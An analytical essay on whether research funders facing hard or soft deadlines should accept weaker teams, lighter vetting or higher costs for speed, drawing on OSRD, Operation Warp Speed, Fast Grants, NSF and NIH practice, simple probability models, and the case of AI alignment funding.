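# Speed versus quality when funding research under a hard deadline

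## The choice a funder faces when time is short

Research funders sometimes need a result by a certain date, and they can often get work started sooner by accepting lower quality. Suppose a funder needs a result in two years. A good-enough team can start immediately and would have 24 months for the work, while a better team is free in nine months and would have 15. The better team would get more done by the deadline only if it worked more than 1.6 times as fast.

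The good-enough team is a *weaker team* only in the sense that it is less likely to produce the result in any given month than the team the funder could get by waiting. Its members may be very able people who are new to the problem. Real cases are more complicated than the example because the date may be a guess, the funder may misjudge which team is better, and money may make the better team available sooner. The US government faced choices like this during the Second World War and the COVID-19 pandemic, and some funders of research on the safety of artificial intelligence believe they face one now.

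### Hard and soft deadlines

A *hard deadline* is a date after which a research result loses all or nearly all of its value. The European Space Agency (ESA) has one for its Ramses mission. On 13 April 2029 the asteroid Apophis, about 375 metres across, will pass within 32,000 km of Earth, and the Ramses spacecraft is to fly alongside it and record how Earth's gravity alters its surface, shape and spin. An asteroid this large comes this close once in 5,000 to 10,000 years. According to ESA's *Ramses* page, the spacecraft must launch in April 2028 to arrive two months before the flyby. ESA's member states did not commit to the whole mission until November 2025. Waiting for that commitment would have meant a late start, so ESA signed a €63 million contract for preparatory work in October 2024, according to its *IAC 2024 Ramses contract signature* (2024), and reused much of the technology from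 Hera, an earlier asteroid mission.

Even here the deadline applies only to a particular question. NASA has redirected another spacecraft, OSIRIS-APEX, to Apophis. It will arrive about a month after the flyby, so it can study the aftermath but not the asteroid's original state.

Under a *soft deadline*, each month of delay makes a result less valuable, but a late result is still worth having. The search for a COVID-19 vaccine had a soft deadline. The economists Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, cite an estimate that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion in health and economic losses through 2021. A vaccine that came a month later would have prevented less of that loss, but still a great deal of it. Officials set target dates. Moncef Slaoui, chief adviser to the US vaccine programme, predicted a few hundred million doses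 by the end of 2020, a forecast that the trade publication BioCentury later called too optimistic by an order of magnitude. The doses that arrived in 2021 were still well worth having.

How much a funder loses by waiting depends on whether the deadline is hard or soft. If it is hard, an excellent result that comes late is worth next to nothing, so the funder should care about the chance of an adequate result in time. If it is soft, better work may justify a few months' delay. Some hard deadlines fall on a date nobody knows in advance, such as the end of a war. US wartime research on malaria produced the drug chloroquine, which came too late to help win the war. It was a valuable medicine afterwards.

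### The wartime and pandemic programmes

The malaria work belonged to the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the main US agency for civilian war research. President Roosevelt set up its forerunner, the National Defense Research Committee, in June 1940 and placed it inside the new OSRD a year later. The engineer Vannevar Bush led both. OSRD spent about $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts, mostly with universities and firms, and helped pay for the development of radar, the mass production of penicillin and the early work on the atomic bomb.

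The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense launched Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, in May 2020. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020) gives the programme's goal as 300 million doses of a safe, effective vaccine by January 2021. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020.

Fast Grants was private and far smaller. Fortune (2023) reports that it began with a five-minute call in March 2020 between Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who worried that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, was too slow. The fund opened in April, answered its first applicants within 48 hours, and made more than 260 grants over the year from the roughly $50 million it raised.

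Researchers set up emergency medical trials during an outbreak to learn what works while people are still falling ill. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments is the best known. In the United States, a network for large vaccine trials went from an idea in April 2020 to an official part of Operation Warp Speed in May, according to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*. The company Regeneron began a late-stage trial of an antibody treatment that June, had results by September and obtained an emergency authorisation in November. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* presents this sequence as a model.

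### Four meanings of quality

When people say that a funder gave up quality for speed, they may have any of four things in mind.

One thing a funder can give up for speed is the strength of the team, meaning how likely its members are to reach the result in a given month. OSRD gave up little of this, since it favoured contractors who promised what its executive secretary, Irvin Stewart, called "the best results in the shortest possible time".

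Another kind of quality is the merit of the proposal, meaning how good the idea is if competent people carry it out. A deadline pushes funders towards ideas that can be finished soon. OSRD mostly took the basic science of 1940 as given and paid people to apply it. Gross and Sampat also report a concern, raised about the pandemic, that a race for quick results draws too much effort into partial solutions such as repurposed drugs. These can reduce the reward for slower, more valuable work, including vaccines.

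Quality can also mean the depth of *vetting*, the checking a funder does before it pays: review, interviews, references and negotiation. In a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, the fund's founders say that at least three reviewers read each application they funded, whereas a successful NIH application typically goes through 10 to 20 scientists and officials. But the founders also accepted applications only from scientists who ran their own laboratories or research programmes and were already working on COVID-19. This restriction kept the teams strong, which probably made the lighter vetting tolerable.

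The last factor is the standard of proof, or how much evidence a funder or regulator demands before anyone relies on the result. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* points out that the COVID-19 vaccines went through the same sequence of steps as earlier vaccines, including phased trials in people. Warp Speed changed the timing, with companies starting industrial production before the trials had shown that a vaccine worked. The department said this "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk".

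Vetting and the standard of proof deserve separate treatment because different people bear the losses. Light vetting lets through more weak teams and poor ideas, which waste money and months. Most of that damage stays with the funder, or at worst leaves a problem unsolved. A low standard of proof can produce *false assurance*, a wrong finding that something is safe or effective. People who act on it may end up worse off than if nobody had done the research. So a funder can be right to hurry vetting even in a programme where it would be wrong to lower the standard of proof.

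### What a funder can give up instead

A funder short of time is often better off spending more money than accepting lower quality. Gross and Sampat (2021) argue in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* that, in a crisis, spending too much on research is likely to do far less harm than spending too little. OSRD paid generous overheads, 50 percent for universities and 100 percent for firms, to persuade them to lend their best people. The funder in the opening example might likewise pay the better team's employer to release the team on Monday.

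A funder short of time might also give up fairness in distributing grants. Public funders usually try to spread grants across regions and institutions, and Gross and Sampat count this among the ordinary goals that can get in the way of a crisis response. The Fast Grants founders say they looked for promising projects fast and did not try "to optimize for perfection or fairness". They also recall that some agencies opposed the RECOVERY trial because an expedited process seemed unfair to them. But giving up fairness may not save time. Senator Harley Kilgore, OSRD's leading critic during the war, held that its reliance on elite institutions shut out useful ideas and so slowed the work.

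Cutting paperwork seems to do even less harm. OSRD's contractors nearly always began work under letters of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract, and Fast Grants asked its recipients for one paragraph a month. The harm from keeping poor records tends to appear later, when outsiders try to learn from a programme. In 2021, Gross and Sampat could not establish exactly how Warp Speed had set its priorities.

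A funder can also accept duplication. OSRD's medical committee backed both a large effort to synthesise penicillin and a separate effort to produce more of the natural kind. Bush and others had expected synthesis to be the better route, but it failed during the war, and natural penicillin met the need. Such duplication is a form of insurance, but it works badly where projects compete for a *scarce input*, something that money cannot quickly buy more of. During the pandemic, many separate trials tested a single drug, hydroxychloroquine, while all trials were competing for a limited number of sick patients.

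Funders have also given up some things for speed that don't fit under these headings. OSRD's medical committee supported trials of therapies on prisoners whom researchers had deliberately infected, which raised ethical objections even at the time.

### Why some alignment funders see a deadline

*Alignment research* is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The UK's AI Security Institute, which funds such work, warns that methods that work on today's models may not hold up as systems grow more capable and act more on their own. If so, better methods have to be ready before those systems are. Some funders think this leaves little time. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Its head of AI safety grantmaking writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that transformative AI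 may arrive within the next few years, citing rapid gains in capability, the rise of AI systems that write software, the leading companies' revenue growth and personal daily use of AI. Another grantmaker there reports in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that many employees of those companies expect full automation of AI research in a year or two. These forecasts don't set a firm date, and it is unclear how hard the deadline would be. Late findings would be of little use if an uncontrolled system had already done irreversible harm, but they would still help if developers could correct their systems as they went along. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grantmaking is uncertain about the forecasts and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if powerful AI is a long way off.

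### How far the evidence goes

Much of what we know about funding research in a hurry comes from a few cases that are celebrated because they succeeded. Researchers would have written less about a programme that moved just as fast and hired just as well but achieved nothing. Gross and Sampat end their paper on the economics of crisis research with a list of open questions, including whether there are examples of failed crisis programmes and what they could teach. Until someone assembles those examples, it is hard to say which of OSRD's habits produced its results.

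Much of what we know also comes from the people in charge. Histories of OSRD rely on accounts by Stewart, Bush and Bush's deputy, James Conant. Bush thought the agency's methods "a richly suggestive guide for other undertakings". Gross and Sampat (2020) quote him in *Organizing Crisis Innovation* before setting out their own doubts about generalising from the war. General Gustave Perna, Warp Speed's chief operating officer, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that the programme's vaccines came from "the greatest public-private partnership in modern times". He may have been right, but he had a stake in how it was judged.

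None of these programmes had a control group. Fast Grants surveyed its recipients, and 64 percent said the work would not have happened without the grant, while another 32 percent said it had gone faster by a few months. But these scientists were describing the value of their own funding to the people who provided it. The founders suspect that most recipients would have found the money eventually. Their best guess is that some important work came about six months sooner, and they say the fund did not change the vaccine timeline. For Warp Speed, the nearest comparison is Pfizer, which took an advance order from the government but no federal money for development. Its vaccine was authorised in the same month as Moderna's, which had federal development money. This comparison is weak evidence, because a large guaranteed order changes what a company is willing to risk.

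Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, provide more rigorous measurements and find that places with heavy OSRD research went on producing more inventions for decades. But this finding concerns the long-run effects of heavy research spending, and it does not show whether a funder should take the team that can start on Monday.

These cases are also hard to apply to a new field because the fast work drew on slow work that others had already done. Before 2020, three NIH grants to the University of Texas at Austin had funded research that produced a stabilised form of the coronavirus's spike protein, which both the Moderna and the Pfizer vaccines used. OSRD likewise relied on pre-war science. It also had a single customer, the military, which could say what it needed and order its own people to use the result. Gross and Sampat doubt that the model would work for a problem such as climate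 change, where there are many scattered users. Alignment research may also lack settled basic science, in which case a funder would gain less there by hurrying than the wartime and pandemic records suggest.

The setbacks in the famous programmes are in some ways better evidence than the successes, because the organisers had no reason to exaggerate them. Chloroquine and synthetic penicillin are two examples. Fast Grants had another setback. Its founders had cut their own decision time to two days, but very few of the US drug trials it funded took place, typically because university review boards were slow to approve them.

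## Working out what a month is worth

To choose between a team that can start now and a better team that starts later, a funder needs to know how much each month of work adds to the chance of success. As a first approximation, suppose a team has the same chance of reaching the result in every month it works, however long it has already been trying. That monthly chance is its *success rate*, r. A team with a success rate of 1/24 takes 24 months on average, but it may succeed in the first month or still have nothing after four years.

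### When the date is known

If a team has L months left before a hard deadline, its chance of success is

1 − e^(−rL)

where e is about 2.718. The term e^(−rL) is the chance that all L months go by without a result. A team with a success rate of 1/24 and 24 months to work has a 63 percent chance.

Economists use the same assumption to study companies racing for a patent. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, gave her race a fixed end, which she called "the calendar date of Doomsday". She noted that a constant success rate suits people who know very little about where the answer lies, since each new piece of knowledge is then equally likely to solve the problem.

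Now let r_w be the weaker team's success rate and r_s the stronger team's. The weaker team's *relative speed*, q, is r_w divided by r_s. With T months to the deadline, the weaker team can work for all of them, while a stronger team that arrives after d months can work for T − d. Their chances are equal when r_w × T = r_s × (T − d). Dividing both sides by r_s and rearranging gives the break-even wait:

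d = (1 − q)T

Waiting for the stronger team is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than the break-even time. If the deadline is 24 months away, and the stronger team has a success rate of 1/24 and the weaker team a rate of 1/36, the relative speed is two-thirds and the break-even time is 8 months.

| Choice | Months of work | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker team now | 24 | 49% |
| Stronger team after 6 months | 18 | 53% |
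| Stronger team after 8 months | 16 | 49% |
| Stronger team after 9 months | 15 | 46% |

The break-even wait depends on the teams' relative speed and the time left, but not on how hard the problem is. This helps because a funder can often judge that one team is about two-thirds as fast as another without having any idea whether either will succeed. Small errors near the break-even point also matter little. In this example, waiting nine months when the limit was eight lowers the chance of success by about two percentage points.

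The same formula gives the value of a month. If the stronger team could start after five months instead of six, its chance of success would rise from 52.8 to 54.7 percent. A funder who values the result at $100 million should pay up to about $1.9 million for the earlier start. Each month is worth more when fewer remain. With six left, losing one would lower the stronger team's chance of success by more than three percentage points. Reinganum found a similar pattern in her model of a patent race, where companies spend more on research as the end date approaches.

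### When nobody knows the date

Many deadlines fall on a date the funder can only guess. The simplest model gives the deadline a constant chance, h, of arriving in any month. If h is 1/24, the deadline is 24 months away on average.

The team and the deadline are now in a race. A team that starts at once reaches the result first with probability r/(r + h). For a team that starts after d months, the funder must multiply this by e^(−hd), the chance that the deadline has not arrived during the wait. The two teams are equally good choices when

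e^(−hd) × r_s/(r_s + h) = r_w/(r_w + h)

and solving for d gives the break-even wait:

d = (1/h) ln[(r_s/(r_s + h)) / (r_w/(r_w + h))]

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the same two teams and h = 1/24, the weaker team has a 40 percent chance if it starts now. The stronger team would have a 50 percent chance if it started now, but this falls to 39 percent if it starts in six months. The break-even wait is about 5.4 months, compared with 8 when the date was certain.

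| Average time to the deadline | Break-even wait, date known | Break-even wait, date unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 months | 3.5 months |
| 24 months | 8 months | 5.4 months |
| 60 months | 20 months | 8 months |

Uncertainty about the deadline favours the early start, because an early deadline reduces the value of waiting more than a late one increases it. With h = 1/24, there is a 22 percent chance that the deadline arrives within six months, before the stronger team has done anything. It could also arrive after five years or more, but by then either team would probably have succeeded. So a funder who puts a best guess at the date into the simpler rule will tend to wait too long.

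A constant monthly chance is an extreme assumption, and most funders know a little more about when the deadline will arrive. Suppose it cannot arrive in the first year, and then has a 1/12 chance of arriving each month. The average time to the deadline is still 24 months, and the break-even wait is about 6.8 months. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) applied a more elaborate model to funders who did not know when artificial general intelligence would arrive. They tentatively concluded that these funders, who were together spending at most 3 percent of their capital a year, should spend at least 5 percent.

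### Starting one team and adding the other

A funder that can pay for both teams should usually start the weaker one now and add the stronger one when it becomes available. In the example with a known date, the weaker team works for 24 months and the stronger team for the last 18. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − e^(−(24/36 + 18/24)), or about 76 percent, well above either team's chance alone. This figure assumes that the teams fail for unrelated reasons. If both rely on the same mistaken idea, the second team adds much less.

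Even a funder who can pay only one team at a time can pay the weaker team for the first six months and then switch to the stronger one. This gives a 60 percent chance, compared with 53 percent for waiting for the stronger team.

A funder has to choose between the teams only when the weaker team's work takes something from the stronger team, such as its budget or a scarce input like expert supervisors or trial patients. In the model, a month of the weaker team's work is worth q months of the stronger team's, so with q at two-thirds, six months are worth four. Hiring the weaker team for those six months as a stopgap is a mistake only if it would make the stronger team lose more than four months of work.

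### A team that could never solve the problem

If a team's success rate is constant, it will succeed eventually. But a real team may lack a skill or idea that the problem requires, in which case extra time does not help.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the weaker team is in this position. Its chance of success by month 24 then drops from 49 to 39 percent, and the break-even wait rises from 8 months to about 12. The funder would also be slow to discover the mistake. After a year without a result, the probability that the team is capable would fall only from 80 to 74 percent, because even a capable team would often have no result by then.

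If the problem may be impossible for anyone, as opposed to too hard for a particular team, both teams' chances shrink in the same proportion and the break-even wait does not change. Doubt about the problem does make early work more informative, though. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studied races in which nobody knows the true success rate. A rival's partial success in such a race puts the rival ahead, but it also suggests that the problem may be easier than it looked. A funder has no rival to fear, so only the second effect matters to it. If the weaker team makes progress in its first months, the case for paying for the stronger team as well improves.

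### Teams that learn

A constant success rate also means that a team is no more likely to succeed in its twentieth month than in its first. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, criticised earlier models of research races for this assumption. In his model, a team's chance of making the discovery depends on both its current effort and the knowledge it has built up, which may fade as staff leave. The constant-rate model is the special case in which accumulated knowledge has no effect.

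Learning can change the break-even wait a lot in either direction. If both teams start from nothing and their success rates grow in proportion to the time they have worked, the total chance of success depends on the square of that time. The break-even wait becomes (1 − √q)T, where q is now the ratio of the speeds at which the two rates grow. In the example this is 4.4 months instead of 8, because the stronger team loses its most productive months by starting late.

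Often the stronger team already knows the field and only the weaker team has to learn. How long it is worth waiting then depends on how fast the weaker team improves and how good it becomes. If it starts at a rate of 1/36 and steadily catches up with the stronger team over a year, waiting is worthwhile for at most 2 months. If it starts from zero and takes the whole year to reach 1/36, waiting is worthwhile for up to 12 months. A funder considering a new team should therefore ask what the team will be able to do in a year, as well as what it can do today.

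A funder may not be able to make up for a late start by having a team learn faster. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) reports that fertility clinics in the United Kingdom that built up experience faster had lower success rates, and that the problem was worse at clinics treating mainly complex cases. Treating patients is not the same as research, but the finding suggests that some learning takes calendar time, however much work a team does each month.

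### What earlier vaccines were worth

In the simplest case of a soft deadline, each month of delay loses the same amount of value and the result stays useful however late it arrives, so only the average finishing time matters. The weaker team takes 36 months on average and the stronger team takes 24 plus the wait, so the break-even wait is 12 months, compared with 8 for the hard deadline in two years. The funder still needs to estimate how much value each month of delay loses.

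The best-known attempt to put a figure on this concerns COVID-19 vaccines. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) estimated that the capacity to deliver 3 billion courses of vaccine a year was worth $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 for each course of annual capacity. Buyers were paying between $6 and $40 a course.

In *Supplementary Materials for Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), the economists assumed that without vaccines the pandemic would do $1 trillion of harm a month until the end of 2022. They doubled the monthly loss of output implied by an International Monetary Fund estimate to allow for illness, deaths and lost schooling. In their model, the first doses did the most good because they went to the people at greatest risk, so vaccinating a quarter of a country's population removed 40 to 60 percent of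 its harm, and vaccinating 70 percent removed all of it. Half of the capacity was to be ready in January 2021 and the rest in April. The economists added up the harm avoided over 24 months.

| Annual capacity (billion courses) | Total benefit | Added by the last billion | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.5 trillion | $10.5 trillion | 66 |
| 2 | $15.0 trillion | $4.5 trillion | 34 |
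| 3 | $17.4 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 23 |
| 4 | $18.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 18 |
| 5 | $19.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 14 |

The result depends most on the assumed monthly harm. Counting only lost output halves the estimate to about $2,900 a course, which is still more than 70 times the highest price. Other published estimates of the harm imply $2.6 trillion or $3.5 trillion a month worldwide, which would raise the value. The shape of the benefit curve matters less. If every dose does equal good until a country reaches 70 percent coverage, the total falls only to $15.6 trillion. A more serious weakness is the assumption that only vaccination reduces the monthly harm. If people would have adapted, or gained immunity from infection, the true figure would be lower.

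The $5,800 is also an average over all 3 billion courses, and a government deciding whether to build more capacity needs to know what an additional course is worth. Castillo and colleagues put this at $989 if another billion courses of capacity came online in April 2021 and $576 if it came online in July, both still far above the prices paid. Advocates tend to quote the average, as the Center for Global Development (CGD) did in 2026 when it urged philanthropists with new money from AI to pay for innovations that markets neglect.

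The three-month delay from April to July cost the world $413 billion, or about $138 a month for each course of capacity. That monthly cost is more than three times the highest price of a course. Yet the usual contracts gave companies little reason to hurry. A company that has sold a fixed number of courses can save money by building a small factory and filling the order slowly, with no loss of revenue. Castillo and colleagues therefore recommended that governments pay for capacity as well as for doses.

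They also used their benefit curve for upper-middle-income countries to compare speed with quality, and found that a vaccine 70 percent effective and available immediately would do as much good as one 95 percent effective that arrived two months later. So even a large improvement in quality justified only a short wait. The comparison takes both vaccines' effectiveness as known, so it does not show that a regulator could have skipped the trials that measure it.

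### What it costs to save a month

A funder who knows what a month is worth can compare it with the cost of saving one. The economist F. M. Scherer worked on this problem in the 1960s, after studying weapons programmes with M. J. Peck. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), Scherer recalls that they identified three ways to finish a project sooner by spending more. A manager can assign more people, though each one adds less than the last. A manager can also start later steps before earlier ones have yielded all their information, which wastes some work, or pay for several approaches at once in case some fail.

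All three become more expensive as the schedule gets shorter. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) shows why for a project with many possible approaches, each unlikely to work. One of its examples has ten approaches, each with a 20 percent chance of success. Trying all ten gives an 89 percent chance that at least one works. If each approach costs $1 million and takes one period, and the project stops as soon as something works, the paper's formulas give the following averages.

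| Approaches tried at a time | Average duration (periods) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | $4.5 million |
| 2 | 2.5 | $5.0 million |
| 5 | 1.3 | $6.6 million |
| 10 | 1.0 | $10.0 million |

Working slowly saves money because an early success makes the remaining attempts unnecessary. Trying two approaches at a time instead of one saves two periods and adds about $500,000 to the cost. Trying ten instead of five saves only a third of a period and adds $3.4 million, or more than $10 million per period saved. Speed also costs more when the funder wants a higher chance of success. Scherer found that doing all the work in one period cost about 4.3 times as much as spreading it over 25 periods for a 99 percent chance of success, but only 1.4 times as much for a 50 percent chance. These ratios held whether each approach had a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of working.

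Scherer's rule is to keep shortening the schedule until the cost of saving another month equals the value of having the result a month sooner. For a soft deadline, that value is the benefit people would miss during a month's delay. For a hard deadline, it is the value of avoiding a fall in the chance of success, which was about $1.9 million a month for the funder in the earlier example. In both cases, a funder should pay more for speed when the result is more valuable.

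General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told an informal meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer had partly allowed for this. Staff and buildings cost money for as long as a project runs, so speeding up a very slow project saves money up to a point. Scherer thought most well-run projects were past that point, so going faster would cost more.

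Later measurements suggest that the cost of speed depends on the kind of project. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, examined 459 oil and gas investments and found that finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million on an average project. Only 12 percent of the projects were at a stage where greater speed raised costs. But these companies were mostly building things and had less to discover than a research team does. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, an analysis of twenty factories built abroad with US technology, found that costs rose as schedules shortened, and rose more steeply where nobody had yet used the technology commercially. Research is closer to those cases, so a funder should expect to pay for speed in the research itself. Schriever's view is more plausible for the time a project spends waiting, when salaries continue but no work gets done.

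## Cutting delay before cutting quality

A funder can lose more time to its own procedures than it would lose by waiting for a better team. Suppose the stronger team in the earlier example, with a success rate of 1/24 per month, applies for a grant 24 months before a hard deadline. If the funder takes a year to approve and pay the grant, the team has 12 months to work and a 39 percent chance of success. If the funder paid within a month, the stronger team would have a 62 percent chance, and even a weaker team with a rate of 1/36 would have a 47 percent chance.

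A funder in a hurry should first remove any delay that doesn't improve quality, and only then consider accepting weaker work. This advice would be wrong if there were little such delay, or if the months spent on vetting improved the funder's choices enough to justify the wait.

### Where the months go

An application for the standard NIH research grant takes more than three months to write, and the money takes another 8 to 20 months to arrive, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health*. Review committees, made up mostly of outside scientists, typically meet three times a year for a day or two, so an application waits about four months for its first review. An advisory council at the relevant NIH institute then reviews it again, usually after revisions and appeals.

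Very little of the time applicants wait is spent reading their applications. Reviewers could judge a proposal just as well if they met the week after it arrived. For one of the NIH's smaller grants, the Federation of American Scientists suggests monthly online meetings, which it thinks would cut the minimum wait from nine months to two or three.

Much of the application writing may be unnecessary too. The Federation cites systematic reviews which found that shorter, simpler applications made almost no difference to which projects funders chose. That finding doesn't show whether writing a long application helps scientists plan their work, but the writing does take time away from research. In a survey of Fast Grants recipients, 57 percent said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications.

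After a funder approves a grant, it still has to agree on terms with the applicant's institution and send the money. Even then, the work may not start because it needs other approvals, as happened with Fast Grants' drug trials. A funder could avoid some of this delay by asking applicants to seek those approvals while it is still reviewing their proposals.

A queue does let a funder compare many proposals at once and choose the best. A funder that decides every week has to rely instead on a *funding bar*, the lowest expected value per dollar it will accept. If it sets the bar too low, it may run out of money before the best proposals arrive. OSRD rarely had to worry about this because its budget was effectively unlimited, but Fast Grants did almost at once, and it soon stopped taking applications while it looked for more donors.

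### How OSRD approved work in a week

*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes the different ways OSRD's weapons and medical branches chose projects. In the weapons branch, small specialist sections collected ideas from their own members, the military and Allied governments. They turned the promising ones into proposals with a plan of work, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The branch's committee voted on these proposals every week and sent them to Vannevar Bush for a final decision. A section could take an urgent request straight to Bush, who could approve it immediately.

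The committee could review a project within a week once a section had worked the proposal into shape, though the whole process from idea to approval took longer. The committee had also done some of its vetting in advance. In the summer of 1940 it surveyed universities about their laboratories, staff and current research, and OSRD kept the resulting list, known at the agency as "the Bible", up to date throughout the war. When a new problem came up, a section could quickly see who was equipped to work on it. Any funder that expects to be in a hurry later can also check teams before it has a project for them.

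Negotiation could still take months. Several companies refused to sign the committee's first contracts, which let the government decide who would own their inventions. After long talks, the committee drafted a clause that gave the company first right to a patent and the government a free licence for military use. It kept its original clause for some contracts, such as those for large university programmes where the government supplied much of the equipment. Having two standard clauses presumably saved it from renegotiating patent rights for each contract. Letters of intent kept the remaining negotiations from delaying the work.

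The contracts were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Each specified a problem and a due date for the final report, and left the method to the contractor. This was a form of *staged funding*, in which a funder makes a small first grant and releases more money if early results justify it. A short contract limits the money lost on a bad choice, so the funder can check less beforehand. But the funder needs some sign of progress to judge by, since even a capable team will often have no finished result after six months.

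The medical branch relied more on outside experts. Laboratories sent in proposals, which were given letter grades by more than thirty committees made up of hundreds of leading medical researchers. The branch usually followed their advice. Peer review on this scale was new in American medicine when OSRD introduced it during the war.

### What Fast Grants shows

Fast Grants designed its application form to take less than 30 minutes to complete. It received about 4,000 applications in its first week and more than 6,000 in all. Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, read them. According to the founders' account in Future, each reviewer gave perhaps 20 to 40 hours. That works out to between four and eight minutes per application, so the reviewers must have rejected most of them after a very quick look.

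Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reported that the first round produced 127 awards worth about $21 million within days. Later rounds took up to two weeks because reviewers often needed to examine applicants' earlier results. Tyler Cowen and his colleagues asked some of the applicants about their other funding, and many expected to receive it in six months, or four if they were lucky. One recipient, a team at Yale, showed that saliva tests for COVID-19 could work as well as nasal swabs, which were scarce at the time. Yale's School of Public Health could not fund the work in time.

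Nearly everyone in the recipients' survey said the grant had sped up their work or made it possible. This is evidence that other funders were slow, but much weaker evidence that Fast Grants chose well. The survey left out the thousands of scientists whom the fund had turned down. Some of them may have had better projects, and some may have found other money and finished just as quickly as the winners. The survey also did not compare the fund's choices with those a slower review would have made. The founders doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions, but they are judging their own work. A funder could check this cheaply by having a second group of reviewers study a sample of applications at length, then following both the successful and the rejected projects.

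### Two agencies in the same pandemic

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic science outside medicine, had paid for almost no pandemic research in the decade before COVID-19. It called for proposals in April 2020, and its pandemic grants peaked the next month. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had been accepting proposals since February, but its grants peaked in September, as they do in an ordinary year. These figures come from the Institute for Progress' *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023). The NSF made more than 800 pandemic grants in 2020, worth $140 million. The NIH spent about ten times as much.

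The law explains much of the difference. NSF staff may approve some small grants for urgent or exploratory work without outside review, and they usually get the money to researchers in less than a month. Almost all of the NSF's pandemic grants were approved this way. But Congress requires the NIH to seek outside review for most of its grants.

But outside review can be quick. RADx-Tech, an NIH programme that paid mostly businesses to produce more COVID-19 tests, took an average of 35 days to fund successful applicants. Its outside reviewers, many of them from industry, worked 40-hour weeks for little or no pay and helped applicants fill gaps in their applications during the review. The Institute for Progress doubts that the NIH could count on so much donated effort in normal times, but a funder with money and little time could pay for it. Cowen similarly advised other funders to put their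 best people on the job full time.

The comparison between the agencies has some weaknesses. The NSF's fast grants had a ceiling of $200,000 or $300,000 and lasted a year or two at most, so a mistake wasted less money than it would on a typical NIH grant. It is also unclear how good the NSF's choices were. The Institute for Progress, which wants the NIH to have the same freedom, points to successes such as the Johns Hopkins COVID-19 dashboard, but a few good examples do not show what the average grant achieved. The Institute replies that the average matters little in a crisis, when a funder's record depends on its few biggest successes. This is a good argument for tolerating weak projects that only waste money, but not for tolerating projects that use up a scarce input, such as trial patients, or that may give false assurance.

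The NSF has longer experience with light review. From 1990 to 2006, its Small Grants for Exploratory Research let staff fund short projects, at first up to $200,000, based on a proposal of a few pages and their own judgement. In *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, Wagner and Alexander (2013) examined the 4,972 awards using citations, interviews and a survey. They linked more than 10 percent of the projects to transformative results, meaning work that went beyond accepted theories or methods. They had expected a much lower rate from a high-risk programme, so they suspected that staff had chosen safe projects.

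The evaluation had no control group, and urgent projects made up less than 5 percent of the awards in any year, so it is better evidence for light vetting of small grants than for hurrying. Light vetting also involved more checking than the paperwork shows. Most awards followed a conversation between a staff member and the researcher, and in 2005 the NSF approved 76 percent of these applications, more than three times its usual rate. Staff had probably talked many researchers out of weak ideas before the researchers wrote them up, which saved both sides time.

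Yet the staff made little use of this freedom. A review in 2001 found that the programme took up about 0.6 percent of the NSF's budget, although the rules allowed 5 percent. Wagner and Alexander suggest that the agency may not have rewarded people for taking risks. Even in 2020, the two programmes that replaced it took up less than 3 percent combined, according to the Good Science Project's *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF*. A funder that wants faster decisions probably has to make speed part of someone's job.

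### How much reviewers can tell

A funder might be right to accept the delay if longer review led to much better choices. The largest study of the question is by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, who compared review scores with results for more than 100,000 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* explains that projects with better scores tended to have more papers, patents and citations, even among similar applicants in the same field and year. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer high-impact papers.

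Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), reanalysed the same data and found the scores much less useful. They looked only at the 102,740 projects that scored in the best 20 percent, because the NIH now seldom funds anything below that level. Within this group, scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. Projects in the top 2 percent earned more citations, but below that the scores had almost no predictive value.

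Clancy thinks the two studies disagree mainly because they treat citations differently. A few very successful papers dominate citation counts, so Clancy prefers Li and Agha's method, which compares proportional differences, to Fang and colleagues' use of raw counts. Even with Li and Agha's method, a proposal with the top score was only about twice as likely to lead to a one-in-a-thousand paper as one at the tenth percentile.

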